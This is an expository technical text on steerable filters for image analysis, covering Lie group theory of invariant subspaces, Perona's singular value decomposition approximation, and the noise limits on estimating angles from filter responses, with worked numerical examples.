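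The first example is the pair cos kx and sin kx. Their derivatives are −k sin kx and k cos kx, so the rows of B are (0, −k) and (k, 0), and its eigenvalues are the imaginary numbers ik and −ik. The exponential exp(τB) is a rotation by the angle kτ, so the coordinates move on a circle. With k = 2, a shift by π/4 takes the coordinates (3, 4) to (−4, 3), keeping their length at 5, and a shift by π returns them to (3, 4). As Hel-Or and Teo point out, such a pair can determine a shift only up to multiples of 2π/k.

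With a real eigenvalue λ, the function is e^(λx), and a shift of τ multiplies its coordinate by e^(λτ). If λ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, a shift of one unit doubles the coordinate, for example from 5 to 10. Doubling the picture's contrast has the same effect. Direction can't distinguish the two changes, because in one dimension it is only a plus or minus sign, and neither change affects the sign.

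The functions 1, x and x²/2 behave differently again. Their derivatives are 0, 1 and x, so B is nilpotent, which means that some power of it is zero, in this case the third. The exponential series stops after the τ² term. If the coordinates are a, b and c, a shift by τ changes them to

a, b + τa, and c + τb + ½τ²a.

These functions are called moment filters because their responses are the total brightness of the picture, the brightness weighted by position, and half the brightness weighted by squared position. A point of light has coordinates (1, 0, 0) at x = 0, (1, 2, 2) at x = 2, and (1, 4, 8) at x = 4. These coordinate vectors lie on a parabola, at distances 1, 3 and 9 from the origin, although the light is equally bright each time.

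Every other case is a combination of these. A change of basis puts any matrix B into Jordan form, which has blocks along the diagonal, each with a single eigenvalue. A block with k rows and eigenvalue λ contributes the k functions e^(λx), x e^(λx), …, x^(k−1) e^(λx).

| Eigenvalues of B | Functions | Path of the coordinates under shifts |
|---|---|---|
| ik and −ik | cos kx, sin kx | Circle |
| One real number λ | e^(λx) | Straight line away from or towards the origin |
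| a + ik and a − ik | e^(ax) cos kx, e^(ax) sin kx | Spiral |
| 0, in one block of three rows | 1, x, x²/2 | Parabola |

This list for shifts also works for other one-parameter groups, because each of them becomes a shift after a suitable change of coordinates. For scaling along x, the new coordinate is ln x. An exponential in ln x is a power of x, and a wave in ln x is a function such as cos(k ln x). If k is about 9.06, doubling the scale leaves this wave unchanged.

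### Where length measures contrast

Changing the contrast leaves the direction unchanged in all of these subspaces, as it did for the edge filter. But the length can change even when the contrast doesn't. Moving the point of light by two units, for example, made its vector three times as long. A longer vector therefore reliably means higher contrast only when the vectors being compared lie on the same ray from the origin.

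Hel-Or and Teo look for quantities that can replace the length. A function of the coordinates is invariant if it stays constant along every path that the transformation traces. For cos kx and sin kx, they show that every invariant is a function of the energy, which is the sum of the squared coordinates. The moment filters have two independent invariants, a and ac − ½b². The first is the total brightness, and the second measures how widely the brightness spreads and is zero for a single point. The position of the light is b/a, which depends only on the direction. The direction therefore still identifies the value, but a, rather than the length, measures the amount.

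Two real eigenvalues can have a similar effect. Suppose one coordinate doubles with each unit of shift while the other halves, so that (4, 4) becomes (8, 2) and then (16, 1). The ratio of the coordinates gives the shift, and their product stays at 16 because it depends only on the pattern and its contrast. The vector's length changes with the shift, from 5.7 to 8.2 to 16.

The rule that length encodes how much and direction encodes which value therefore holds in full only where the group acts by rotations. B must be diagonalizable over the complex numbers, with every eigenvalue imaginary or zero. There are then coordinates in which no shift changes any vector's length.

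A poor choice of basis can make the length of the coordinate vector appear to vary with position. Hel-Or and Teo consider the span of sin³x, cos³x, cos²x sin x and sin²x cos x, which is the subspace needed for the cosine-cubed filter. A point of light at x = 0 has coordinates (0, 1, 0, 0), with length 1. At x = π/4, all four coordinates are 0.354 and the length is 0.707. B has the eigenvalues i, −i, 3i and −3i, so the same subspace is also the span of cos x, sin x, cos 3x and sin 3x. In this second basis, the length is 1.414 wherever the point lies.

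### Why whole harmonics appear

For rotation, the condition holds automatically because a full turn restores every picture. The matrix exp(2πB) must therefore equal I, so each eigenvalue λ must satisfy e^(2πλ) = 1, which gives λ = in for an integer n. Jordan blocks larger than 1×1 are also impossible, because their exponentials contain terms proportional to τ, which would not vanish after a full turn.

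The remaining separate blocks are a fixed axis for n = 0 and, for every other harmonic in the subspace, a plane in which turning the picture by θ turns the coordinates by nθ. These blocks are irreducible, meaning that none contains a smaller invariant subspace apart from the origin. In a plane with n = 1, for example, a turn of 10 degrees moves every line through the origin, so none of them is invariant. With complex coordinates, each plane would split further into the two functions e^(inφ) and e^(−inφ). Hel-Or and Teo's table of subspaces for rotation also includes functions such as φ, but φ jumps where the circle closes, so it works only over a limited range of angles.

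The same splitting occurs for every compact commutative group. "Compact" means that the parameters have a closed and bounded range, as angles do, and "commutative" means that the order of the transformations doesn't matter. If there are two angles, θ and ψ, each plane has two whole numbers, n and m, and its coordinates turn by nθ + mψ. A single plane gives only this combination, so finding both angles requires a second plane with different numbers.

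The group that counts through the days of the week gives similar blocks, which rotate by whole multiples of a seventh of a turn. But its steps can't be made arbitrarily small, so it has no infinitesimal generator, and the theory does not determine what a point between two days represents.

### Several parameters

A group with several parameters has one generator for each, and each generator needs its own matrix, with L₁Φ = B₁Φ, L₂Φ = B₂Φ and so on. The interpolation matrix is a product of exponentials, one per parameter.

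If the generators commute (L₁L₂ = L₂L₁), the order of the product doesn't matter. Shifts along x and along y commute, and so do rotation and uniform scaling. For such pairs, Hel-Or and Teo obtain the invariant subspaces by multiplying the functions for one parameter by the functions for the other. For example, a harmonic in φ times a wave in ln r belongs to a small subspace in which one can steer both angle and size. A picture has two coordinates and allows only two independent shifts, so a group with more than two parameters that acts on it cannot be commutative.

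Michaelis and Sommer mistakenly list a third pair of transformations as commuting. Both are hyperbolic stretches, which lengthen a picture in one direction and compress it in the perpendicular one. The stretch along the axes has the generator L₁ = x d/dx − y d/dy, and the stretch along the diagonals has the generator L₂ = y d/dx + x d/dy. Multiplying these out gives L₁L₂ − L₂L₁ = 2(x d/dy − y d/dx), which is twice the rotation generator instead of zero.

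Scaling and shifting along a line don't commute either. Doubling 3 and then adding 1 gives 7, while adding 1 first and then doubling gives 8. Hel-Or and Teo steer both with the functions x and 1, using an interpolation matrix with rows (e^(τ₁), τ₂) and (0, 1). The constant function spans an invariant line, but x doesn't, since every shift adds a constant to it. No change of basis can separate the two, so this subspace doesn't split into irreducible blocks.

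Adding a transformation can also make small subspaces impossible. Under shifts alone, cos kx and sin kx span an invariant plane. If the picture can also rotate, the subspace must contain waves in every direction, which no finite basis can produce. Hel-Or and Teo reach this result with the rotation generator, which multiplies a function such as e^(αx) by another power of y each time it is applied, so new functions keep appearing. Only polynomials in x and y up to some order still give a finite subspace, and under shifts their coordinates behave like those of the moment filters. In one run, Teo and Hel-Or's procedure needed four basis functions to steer a cubic polynomial under rotation and uniform scaling. It needed ten, the complete set up to third order, to steer the same polynomial under rotation and shifts.

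The steerable pyramid avoids this difficulty by applying its filters across the whole image, so the few filters at each position only have to span a rotation-invariant subspace.

Rotations in three dimensions are compact but don't commute. Turning the point (1, 0, 0) by 90 degrees about the z-axis and then about the x-axis takes it to (0, 0, 1), while the opposite order takes it to (0, 1, 0). Rotations about one axis split a three-dimensional subspace into a plane and a fixed line, but each axis gives a different plane, and no plane is invariant under all rotations. The irreducible blocks therefore have 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on dimensions. Their basis functions are the spherical harmonics, which are to the sphere what sines and cosines are to the circle.

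Because the group is compact, the vector's length still measures contrast in suitable coordinates. For example, the three first derivatives of a three-dimensional Gaussian give a vector that rotates with the object. But rotating the object about the vector's axis leaves the vector unchanged, so its direction determines only two of the three rotation parameters.

### The dispute over the general theory

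Hel-Or and Teo credit the closure theorem to Shun-ichi Amari, who had published it by 1978 as a way to find features of a pattern that a transformation preserves. They applied it to steerable filters and motion estimation, and added the complete list of subspaces for one-parameter groups and commuting pairs.

Michaelis and Sommer had already applied Lie groups to steerable filters, using the eigenfunctions of the generator as basis filters. For shifts, these are the complex waves e^(ikx), and the eigenvalues give the interpolation functions e^(ikτ). They also proved that waves are the best choice when the number of basis filters is limited. If the shifted copies of a periodic filter are the rows of a matrix, each row is the previous one shifted by one place. A Fourier transform diagonalises any such matrix, so keeping the strongest waves gives the smallest total squared error. This holds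 for shifts and rotations. For scaling, it holds only if the error is measured in terms of ln r, and a basis computed for a particular filter can give a smaller error on the original image.

However, eigenfunctions don't cover every case that Hel-Or and Teo's theorem covers. The only polynomial eigenfunctions of d/dx are constants, so eigenfunctions can't span 1, x and x²/2. Three moment filters steer x²/2 exactly, but its Fourier series on a finite interval has infinitely many terms. Hel-Or and Teo made the same criticism more generally, saying that the restriction to orthogonal functions limits the groups that Michaelis and Sommer can treat.

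In *An Unified Theory for Steerable and Quadrature Filters* (2006), Krajsek and Mester argued that Michaelis and Sommer's approach handles only commutative groups, and that Teo and Hel-Or's generator chain can fail. Their example is exp(−x²) under rotation. Applying the generator once multiplies this function by 2xy. Applying it again gives a fourth-order polynomial times the function, and each further application raises the order by two, so the chain never ends.

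The calculation is right. The problem is the filter, which contains every even harmonic and so, by Freeman and Adelson's count, has no finite basis for any method to find. Teo and Hel-Or had promised a minimal basis only for steerable filters, and said that the procedure might never stop for others. For these, their *A Computational Approach to Steerable Functions* (1997) already offered approximate steering over a range of parameters. Krajsek and Mester first approximate the filter with functions from finite invariant subspaces, then steer the approximation exactly, as Hel-Or and Teo had also proposed.

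Krajsek and Mester's more substantial addition is a method for compact groups whose transformations don't commute. The generators of such a group don't share a full set of eigenfunctions, so Krajsek and Mester use a Casimir operator, a combination of products of generators that commutes with every transformation in the group. Transforming an eigenfunction of this operator gives another eigenfunction with the same eigenvalue, so the eigenfunctions for each eigenvalue span an invariant subspace.

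For rotations in three dimensions, the Casimir operator is the sum of the squares of the three generators. It multiplies x, y and z each by −2, so these three belong to the same block. The function x² splits into r²/3, with eigenvalue 0, and x² − r²/3, with eigenvalue −6. The first forms a one-dimensional block and the second belongs to a five-dimensional block, so steering x² times a round window takes six basis filters. Krajsek and Mester find the other functions in a block by repeatedly applying the generators to one of them. This is Teo and Hel-Or's procedure applied to one piece of the filter at a time.

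Krajsek and Mester recommend polynomials for groups that are neither compact nor commutative, but their reason, that no Lie group transformation changes a polynomial's order, is too general. Rotations and scalings preserve the order, and shifts never raise it, but Hel-Or and Teo's table includes the projective transformation that sends x to x/(1 + τx). Its generator, −x² d/dx, turns x into −x², then into 2x³, and keeps raising the order each time it is applied. If a group combines this transformation with shifts, the constants are the only finite-dimensional subspace of functions of x that it leaves invariant. The method therefore does not work for every Lie group, as was claimed, although it covers the rotations, scalings and shears that image analysis mostly needs.

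They also claim that quadrature filters are a special case of steerable filters. They use one set of basis filters that is symmetric about the centre and another that is antisymmetric. Each set spans subspaces in which the group preserves length, so transformations in the group, such as rotation, do not change the set's energy. To make the total energy independent of phase as well, they require the two sets to have equal summed squared frequency responses at the signal's frequency. The resulting filters are steerable, but this extra requirement does not follow from steerability, and they derive the result for signals with a single wave vector.

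Their formula for the local phase divides the length of the antisymmetric responses by the length of the symmetric ones. Lengths are never negative, so the phase always falls between 0 and 90 degrees. A bright line and a dark line therefore get the same value, although the ordinary cosine and sine pair gives them different values.

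## Approximating a filter that cannot be steered exactly

To find both orientations where two edges meet in a T, a program needs a filter whose response can peak at two angles. The first derivative of a Gaussian can't do this, because its response is a single cosine of the filter's angle whatever the picture contains. Perona's *Deformable kernels for early vision* instead used the second derivative of a Gaussian three times as long as it is wide, together with its quadrature partner. Near a T-junction the energy of this pair had two peaks, one for each edge, and the pair located edges to within about 1 degree and 0.1 pixels. But no finite set of basis filters can steer the pair exactly.

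### Where exact steering runs out

A circle drawn around the centre of a long, narrow filter crosses the filter in two short stretches, so the filter's values around the circle form a curve with two narrow bumps. Building such a curve takes many harmonics. For the elongated Gaussian, the higher harmonics get weaker but never reach zero, so Freeman and Adelson's count of the basis filters needed to steer it exactly is infinite.

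Practical filters also can't be steered exactly under shifts, because they are zero outside a limited stretch. By the closure theorem, the functions that steer exactly under shifts are built from waves, exponentials and polynomials, and none of these is zero outside such a stretch. Teo and Hel-Or, in *Design of Multi-Parameter Steerable Functions Using Cascade Basis Reduction*, give the example of a raised cosine, a single hump that falls to zero on both sides. Copies shifted by one width, two widths and so on don't overlap, so none is a weighted sum of the others. Steering the hump over all shifts would therefore take infinitely many basis functions.

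A change of scale is a shift in ln r, so it has the same problem, and it seems to have another at the centre of the filter. The waves that Michaelis and Sommer use to steer scale in a picture have the form cos(5 ln r)/r. This function completes a cycle each time r shrinks by a factor of about 3.5, so it oscillates infinitely many times as it approaches the centre, and dividing by r makes the oscillations grow without limit.

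Michaelis and Sommer showed that this singularity is harmless. The rings near the centre have so little area that the filter's product with the wave still has a finite sum. Plotted against ln r, the crowded cycles are the endless cycles of an ordinary wave, which can be handled as usual by limiting the range. Simoncelli and colleagues had avoided a similar singularity in their frequency responses by replacing the logarithm near zero with a nearly straight line. Their filters are therefore not exact rescalings of one another. Michaelis and Sommer's filters do not need this adjustment.

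The range must be limited, though. Perona points out that no finite set of filters gives even a good approximation over an unbounded range of scales. Teo and Hel-Or call steering over a limited range "local" steerability, and most practical filters can be steered only locally under shifts and scalings.

### Position and scale together

The conflict between skipping positions and skipping scales remains even when the range is limited. The ideal filter for skipping positions has a sharp cut-off in frequency, but Simoncelli and colleagues note that it extends infinitely far in space and steers very badly in scale.

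Their one-dimensional transform keeps every position. They also suggest accepting some error in both parameters and designing the filters to minimise it, which gets easier as the samples get denser. One can also give up interpolation in one parameter and require only that the squares of the basis functions add up to a constant, as the steerable pyramid does for scale. This weaker condition is enough to rebuild the image, but not to interpolate in that parameter.

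Their example of the difference is a filter that averages a signal over an interval of length 1, applied at whole-number positions. The squares add up to 1 everywhere. A single spike at 0.2 gives the same responses as a single spike at 0.8, namely 1 for the interval from 0 to 1 and 0 for the others. The interval from 0.5 to 1.5 contains only the spike at 0.8, so its response cannot be calculated from the stored ones.

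### Perona's decomposition

If exact steering is impossible, one can ask which n basis filters come closest. Perona's answer works for any smooth family of transformed filters over a limited range:

1. Sample the parameter densely over the range, for example at 128 angles around a full turn.
2. Compute the transformed filter at each sample, write its pixels as a column, and stack the columns into a matrix F.
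3. Take the singular value decomposition F = USVᵀ. The columns of U are filters of unit length at right angles to one another. S is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers in decreasing order, the singular values.
4. Keep the first n columns of U as the basis filters. The first n rows of SVᵀ hold their weights at each sampled parameter value.
5. Increase n until the error is small enough.

The squared error, summed over every pixel of every copy, equals the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values, and no other set of n filters makes it smaller. The same filters also minimise the worst-case squared error in the responses, summed over all the sampled parameter values. For any picture of unit length, this sum is at most the square of the first discarded singular value.

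These n filters are optimal for approximating the filter's shape, on average over the chosen range. A different set of n filters could be best for measuring an edge's orientation, and Perona left open the problem of designing filters directly for a task.

The round second derivative, which three filters steer exactly, illustrates the decomposition. Averaged over all angles, the part that is constant around each circle has two-thirds of the power, and the cosine and sine of the second harmonic have one-sixth each. Keeping two components therefore loses a sixth of the power on average, but the loss varies with the angle. If the two are the constant part and the cosine, the copies at 0 and 90 degrees are exact, while the copy at 45 degrees loses its whole second harmonic and comes out round, with no orientation. The cosine and sine have equal singular values, so one should keep both or drop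 both, which makes the error the same at every angle.

For rotations, the singular values can be found without decomposing the matrix numerically. Perona multiplies the filter by a rotated copy of itself, adds up the products, and plots the sum against the angle of rotation. The Fourier coefficients of this curve are the squares of the singular values, and the weights are sines and cosines. A narrowly tuned filter stops matching its copy after a small rotation, so the curve has a narrow peak and its power spreads over many harmonics.

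### How many components are enough

Perona's example was the pair of filters three times as long as they are wide. Each component is one harmonic, starting with the constant term, so four components correspond to seven real filters. The relative error is the length of the difference between the original and the approximation, divided by the length of the original. Its square is the share of the original's power missing from the approximation.

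| Components kept | Real filters | Relative error | Share of power kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 52% | 73% |
| 9 | 17 | 13.9% | 98.1% |
| 15 | 29 | 2.2% | 99.95% |

Freeman and Adelson's rounder pair also takes seven filters, with the same harmonics. For the elongated pair, those harmonics leave an error of more than half, and each component added after that reduces the error by a quarter or slightly more. Rounder filters need fewer components. For an error of 10%, Perona gives about 3, 6 and 10 components for filters whose length is one, two and three times their width. For an error of 5%, he gives about 3, 7 and 12.

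The components also take less computation to apply than rotated copies of the filter. Two rotated copies needed seven and eight products of a function of x and a function of y to reach 1% accuracy, while two of the components needed one and three.

Steering a filter in scale as well as angle multiplies the number of filters needed. Perona's *Steerable-Scalable Kernels for Edge Detection and Junction Analysis* first decomposes the filter by angle. Each component is a wave in angle times a function of radius. Only the function of radius changes with scale, so a second decomposition is applied to it. Over three octaves, an eightfold range of sizes, the elongated pair took 16 components for angle times 8 for scale, or 128 filters. The target error was 1% at each stage, and the measured error was 2.5%. Allowing 10% error cut the number of filters to about 32.

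### Growing a basis from the generators

Stacking transformed copies becomes impractical with several parameters, because ten samples of each of four parameters give 10,000 columns. The generator procedure of Teo and Hel-Or needs no samples. It applies every generator to every function in the basis so far, and adds a result to the basis only if it isn't a weighted sum of the functions already there.

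For x² under scaling and shifts, the generators are x d/dx and d/dx. Scaling turns x² into 2x², which is only a multiple of x², while shifting gives a new function, 2x. From 2x, scaling gives 2x again and shifting gives the constant 2, which is also new. Both generators turn the constant into 0, so the procedure stops with three functions after seven tests, counting the test of x² itself. If a filter needs n functions under k parameters, each accepted function leads to k tests, so the procedure takes at most nk + 1 tests.

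In *A Computational Group-Theoretic Approach to Steerable Functions*, Teo and Hel-Or describe a numerical method for filters with no finite basis. It ignores a new function when the part of it outside the current basis is small enough, and it limits how many times in a row the generators act. This amounts to a Taylor series around the untransformed filter, so the approximation is excellent for small transformations and gets worse for large ones. When they steered the second derivative of a Gaussian under shifts and rotations, the squared error was negligible near zero shift and rose to about 3% at a shift of one unit.

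Perona's basis instead minimises the average error over the whole range, so it needs fewer functions for the same average error. Teo and Hel-Or later combined the two approaches by first approximating the filter with functions from finite invariant subspaces, then reducing that set with the singular value decomposition. The amount of computation in the second stage depends on the number of functions in the set, however many parameters there are. They used this method to steer a Gabor filter under all four-parameter linear transformations of the plane.

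The approximation in the first stage has to be accurate well beyond the filter itself. Suppose a hump extends from −1 to 1 and has to move by up to one unit either way, so its copies lie between −2 and 2. The functions that approximate it don't vanish outside that region, and moving them left by one unit brings their values from between 2 and 3 into it. They must therefore match the hump, including the zeros around it, from −3 to 3.

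### Weights for an existing filter bank

Sometimes the filters are fixed, for example because they are built into hardware, and only the weights can be chosen. In *Overcomplete Steerable Pyramid Filters and Rotation Invariance*, Greenspan, Belongie and colleagues started from a bank of four Gabor-like quadrature pairs at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Reversing the sign of one member of each pair gives the pair for the opposite direction, so the bank covers eight directions.

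To test whether eight filters were enough, they applied Perona's decomposition to 360 rotated copies. The first seven singular values made up about 99.5% of the sum of all the singular values. They then found the weights β for each target angle by least squares, solving Oβ = r, where O is the matrix of dot products between the bank's filters and r is the vector of their dot products with the target filter. The error of the steered filter stayed below 1% at every angle they tried. The pyramid built on this bank stores 8/3 numbers per pixel, half as many as the four-orientation steerable pyramid.

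They also applied the same weights to the magnitudes of the responses. The formula is only approximate for magnitudes, but the error stayed below 3% for five textures. A Fourier transform of the four magnitudes at each scale then separates the texture from its rotation. For the textures they plotted, the amplitudes stayed nearly the same as the texture turned, while the phase showed how far it had turned.

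Least squares can only find the best mixture the bank allows. If a bank has only second derivatives at 0 and 90 degrees, the best weights for 45 degrees are ½ and ½, which produce the round filter described above and miss a third of the target's power. This shortfall is visible only if one also checks the error.

### What the discarded components contain

Keeping 73% of the elongated pair's power takes 7 dimensions, keeping 98.1% takes 17, and keeping all of it takes infinitely many. The pair's dimension is therefore meaningful only together with a tolerated error. The choice of error measure also matters, since a filter that keeps 98.1% of the power still differs from the original by 13.9% of the original's norm.

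The filter's angle completely determines the last few per cent that an approximation discards, so that part is not noise. For example, the cosine-cubed profile, 0.75 cos φ + 0.25 cos 3φ, has 10% of its power in the third harmonic. Dropping that harmonic leaves a plain cosine, which is broader, whatever the filter's angle. In Perona's tests, a two-component approximation also responded broadly to an edge, and the peak of the response sharpened as he added components.

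The discarded coordinates also follow a regular path. When the filter is at 20 degrees, they are 0.25 cos 60° and 0.25 sin 60°, or 0.125 and 0.217, and they return to these values at 140 and 260 degrees. If the measurements contained random noise, averaging many of them at 20 degrees would shrink the noise but leave these two numbers unchanged. Plotting the discarded coordinates against the angle therefore separates a weak harmonic from noise, which a list of singular values can't do. This matters because a weak harmonic that turns three times as fast as the main one can make the angle reading noticeably more precise.

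## Reading the parameter from the coordinates under noise

Suppose the first derivatives of a Gaussian at 0 and 90 degrees give responses of 3 and 4 at some pixel. These responses are the coordinates of a vector with energy 3² + 4² = 25 and length 5. Its direction is the angle whose cosine is 3/5 and whose sine is 4/5, which is 53.1 degrees. The brightness therefore rises most steeply towards 53.1 degrees, and the steepness is proportional to the vector's length.

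A program should compute the angle with the two-argument arctangent, atan2(4, 3). Swapping the bright and dark sides of an edge changes its coordinates from (3, 4) to (−3, −4), but the ordinary arctangent gives the same angle for both because it takes only the ratio, 4/3.

The coordinates in the plane of the nth harmonic turn n times as fast as the parameter, so dividing their angle by n gives the parameter. For example, the second derivative's responses at 0, 60 and 120 degrees are 75, 75 and 0. The first coordinate is 2/3 of the sum of the responses, each multiplied by the cosine of twice its filter's angle. The second coordinate uses the sine instead. This gives 25 and 43.3, a vector of length 50 at 60 degrees. Here n is 2, so the line's orientation is 30 degrees.

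### Energy and the choice of basis

This procedure assumes that the coordinates move around a circle centred on the origin as the parameter changes, so the energy stays constant. By Proposition 2 of Simoncelli and colleagues, a uniformly sampled transform is shiftable exactly when, for every input, its energy stays constant as the input shifts.

The proof compares waves. Two waves whose frequencies differ by N take the same values at N evenly spaced points, so the samples can't separate them. If the filter passes no such pair, the energy is a sum of squared amplitudes, one for each wave. A shift changes only the phases of the waves, so the energy stays the same. If the filter does pass such a pair, the energy also contains a product of the two amplitudes, which rises and falls with their relative phase as the input shifts. (Simoncelli and colleagues use a single sine wave as the input for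 this second half. In general the input has to contain both waves.)

For the second derivative, three evenly spaced filters keep the energy at 11,250 as the line turns. With only two filters, at 0 and 90 degrees, the energy would fall from 10,000 for a vertical line to 5,000 for a line at 45 degrees.

The result holds only for uniform sampling, and a basis can steer perfectly well without it. First-derivative filters at 0 and 45 degrees span the same plane as those at 0 and 90. For an edge of strength A at angle α, their responses are A cos α and A cos(α − 45°), and the sum of the squares is

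A² [1 + 0.707 cos(2α − 45°)].

For A = 5, the sum of the squared responses varies between 7.3 and 42.7 as the edge turns, and the pair of responses moves around an ellipse. Reading the edge's angle directly from the pair gives poor results, because turning the edge from 0 to 45 degrees changes the apparent angle by only 19 degrees, while turning it from 90 to 135 degrees changes it by 90.

The two responses contain all the information needed, and a change of coordinates corrects the reading. The long axis of the ellipse lies along the diagonal where the two responses are equal. Dividing the component along that axis by 1.307 and the component across it by 0.541 turns the ellipse into a circle of radius A. Another way is to compute the missing 90-degree response as 1.414 times the 45-degree response minus the 0-degree response. For the edge with coordinates (3, 4), the 45-degree filter gives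 4.95, so the 90-degree response is 1.414 × 4.95 − 3 = 4.

The same distortion affects phase when the two filters of a pair don't match, as Fleet and Jepson describe in *Stability of Phase Information*. If the filters' responses are correlated, they trace an ellipse along a diagonal. If one filter passes more power than the other, the ellipse lies along an axis. A quadrature pair avoids both problems, but the first and second derivatives of a Gaussian have the second one, because the first derivative responds more strongly to low frequencies.

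A filter that responds to uniform brightness causes a different error, because it shifts the whole path of the coordinates away from the origin. Suppose the coordinates go around a circle of radius 5 centred on (6, 0). The angle then swings between −56 and 56 degrees instead of completing a turn, and almost every angle in that range occurs at two different phases. The cosine filter in a Gabor pair responds somewhat to uniform brightness. Fleet and Jepson recommend either using filters with a narrow range of frequencies, which keeps this response small, or subtracting the constant part from the filter.

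### How noise moves the angle

Let the true vector have length A, and let each coordinate have independent noise with standard deviation s. The part of the noise along the vector changes its length, and the part across it, t, turns the vector by about t/A radians when t is small compared with A. The standard deviation of the angle is therefore about s/A radians. For s = 0.5 and A = 5, this is 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees. In the plane of the nth harmonic, dividing the angle by n to get the parameter also divides the error by n.

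For noise in the picture itself, the noise s in each coordinate equals the noise per pixel times the length of the filter's weight vector. The three-by-three edge filter with (−1, 0, 1) in each row has a weight vector of length √6, or about 2.45. Independent noise of two grey levels per pixel then gives s = 4.9, so an edge with coordinates (120, 0) has an angular error of about 2.3 degrees, and an edge with half the contrast has twice that error.

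The rule fails when the vector is short. *Susceptibility artefact correction using dynamic graph cuts* (Daga, Pendse and colleagues, 2014) gives the full distribution of the error for brain scans taken during surgery. Each point in the scan has two noisy coordinates, and the angle they define measures local distortions of the magnetic field. With no signal, every angle is equally likely. When A is much larger than s, the error approximately follows a bell curve with standard deviation s/A. The paper's correction method assumes this bell curve, which is adequate even at fairly low signal-to-noise ratios. When estimating the distortion, the method gives more weight to points with longer vectors, where the angle is more reliable.

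Between these extremes, the probability that the angle is wrong by more than 90 degrees is easy to work out, because this happens exactly when the noise along the vector reverses the sign of the component in that direction.

| A divided by s | s/A in degrees | Chance of an error above 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50% |
| 1 | 57 | 16% |
| 2 | 29 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 19 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 5.7 | practically zero |

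Noise also increases the measured length of vectors on average. The expected energy is A² + 2s², so a blank picture produces vectors with an average energy of 2s². About 1% of these are longer than 3s. A program that reads angles from every pixel therefore needs a length threshold, and a threshold below 3s will accept many meaningless angles.

The direction of a short vector can be unreliable even in a picture without noise. Jepson and Fleet (1991), in *Phase singularities in scale-space*, studied the points where a filter pair's response vanishes because different parts of the picture cancel. Phase is usually stable when the picture changes slightly in shape or contrast, but around these points a small shift can turn the vector a long way. Jepson and Fleet also describe a simple way to detect the unstable regions.

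Stereo vision shows how an angular error becomes an error in the parameter. When a pattern is slightly displaced between the left and right views, the displacement is the phase difference divided by the pattern's frequency. For stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, a phase difference of 45 degrees means a displacement of one pixel. If each phase has an independent error of 5.7 degrees, the difference has an error of 8.1 degrees, or about 0.18 pixels. With finer stripes, the same angular error would correspond to a smaller distance, but the range of measurable displacements would also shrink, because phase alone can only identify displacements of less than half a period.

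### Several harmonics at once

With several harmonics, the coordinates are Aₙ cos nθ and Aₙ sin nθ for each harmonic n. Changing θ by a small amount dθ moves the point in the nth plane by nAₙ dθ. The planes are at right angles, so the whole vector moves by

√(Σ n²Aₙ²) dθ.

Noise along the path has standard deviation s in any number of dimensions. The resulting error in θ is s divided by the speed along the path, so its variance is

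s² / Σ n²Aₙ².

The Cramér-Rao bound is the smallest variance that any unbiased estimator of the parameter can have. When errors are small, noise at right angles to the path the vector traces as the parameter changes doesn't affect the estimate. Not knowing the contrast doesn't raise the bound, because changing the contrast moves the vector along its ray, which is at right angles to the path.

If A₁ = 5 and A₃ = 1, the third harmonic has only 4% of the first one's energy, but it contributes 9 × 1 = 9 to the sum, compared with 25 from the first. The bound falls by about 26%, from s²/25 to s²/34. With s = 0.5, the standard deviation falls from 5.7 to 4.9 degrees.

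The cosine-cubed profile has a first harmonic of amplitude 0.75 and a third harmonic of amplitude 0.25. The third harmonic holds only a tenth of the energy, but its phase changes three times as fast with the angle. Since 3 × 0.25 equals 0.75, the two harmonics provide equal information about the angle when noise affects all four coordinates equally. Dropping the third harmonic then doubles the smallest possible variance of the angle estimate.

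The third harmonic leaves three candidate angles, and the reading from the first plane is used to choose between them. Suppose the first plane gives 40 degrees and the vector in the third plane points to 135 degrees. Dividing by 3 leaves 45, 165 and 285 degrees, and 45 is the closest to the first plane's reading. For small errors, the best estimate weights the two readings by their contributions to the sum, which gives (25 × 40 + 9 × 45)/34, or 41.3 degrees. If the noise is strong enough that the wrong candidate is closest, using the third harmonic makes the estimate worse. The bound doesn't account for these large errors.

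The gain also depends on equal noise in every coordinate. If each harmonic has its own noise sₙ, the variance bound becomes 1/Σ(n²Aₙ²/sₙ²). If the third harmonic in the first example had three times as much noise as the first, including it would lower the bound by only 4%.

### The accuracy of steerable detectors

Püspöki, Amini and colleagues (2017), in *Angular Accuracy of Steerable Feature Detectors*, derived this bound for image filters and tested how closely an actual estimator approaches it. They assume a known pattern, such as a junction of three lines, at a known position and an unknown angle. The background is random, with a spectrum that weakens at high frequencies in the same way in every direction, like that of many natural images and microscope pictures. Each measurement filter is one harmonic in angle, and all of them have the same profile from the centre outwards. The variance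 bound is then proportional to

1 / Σ n²|uₙ|²,

where uₙ is the pattern's response in the nth harmonic. The constant part drops out because it does not change as the pattern turns. The bound is also the same at every angle, because the background has no preferred direction.

This formula also determines which harmonics to measure. Perona's decomposition keeps the strongest ones, which is best for reproducing a filter's shape. The best harmonics for estimating a known pattern's angle are those with the largest n|uₙ|. Suppose the first, second and fifth harmonics have strengths |uₙ| of 5, 1.5 and 1, and only two can be kept. The first and second reproduce the shape best, but the first and fifth give a lower bound on the variance of the angle estimate, proportional to 1/50 rather than 1/34.

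Adding more harmonics doesn't always make the error arbitrarily small. If the pattern varies smoothly with angle, the sum of n²|uₙ|² converges and the bound levels off above zero. If the pattern has sharp boundaries in angle, uₙ falls roughly as 1/n, so n²|uₙ|² stays about constant and the bound keeps shrinking as harmonics are added. Püspöki and colleagues calculated the bound for a sharp and a smooth pattern for each of threefold and fourfold symmetry. It fell noticeably only at every third harmonic for the threefold patterns and every fourth for the fourfold ones.

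Using several scales can help where adding harmonics doesn't. In one calculation, the error bound approached zero as finer scales were added, when a smooth junction's fine detail faded more slowly with frequency than the background did. When the detail faded faster than the background, the bound levelled off instead.

Their estimator steers the best available approximation of the pattern through all angles and picks the angle with the largest response. With independent noise of equal strength in every harmonic, this is the maximum likelihood estimate, the angle that makes the measurements most probable. They tested it on 1,000 noisy versions each of two threefold junctions, a T-junction and an arrow. The signal-to-noise ratio was 17.22 decibels, near the lower end of what they consider acceptable image quality. The error stayed slightly above the bound as they added harmonics.

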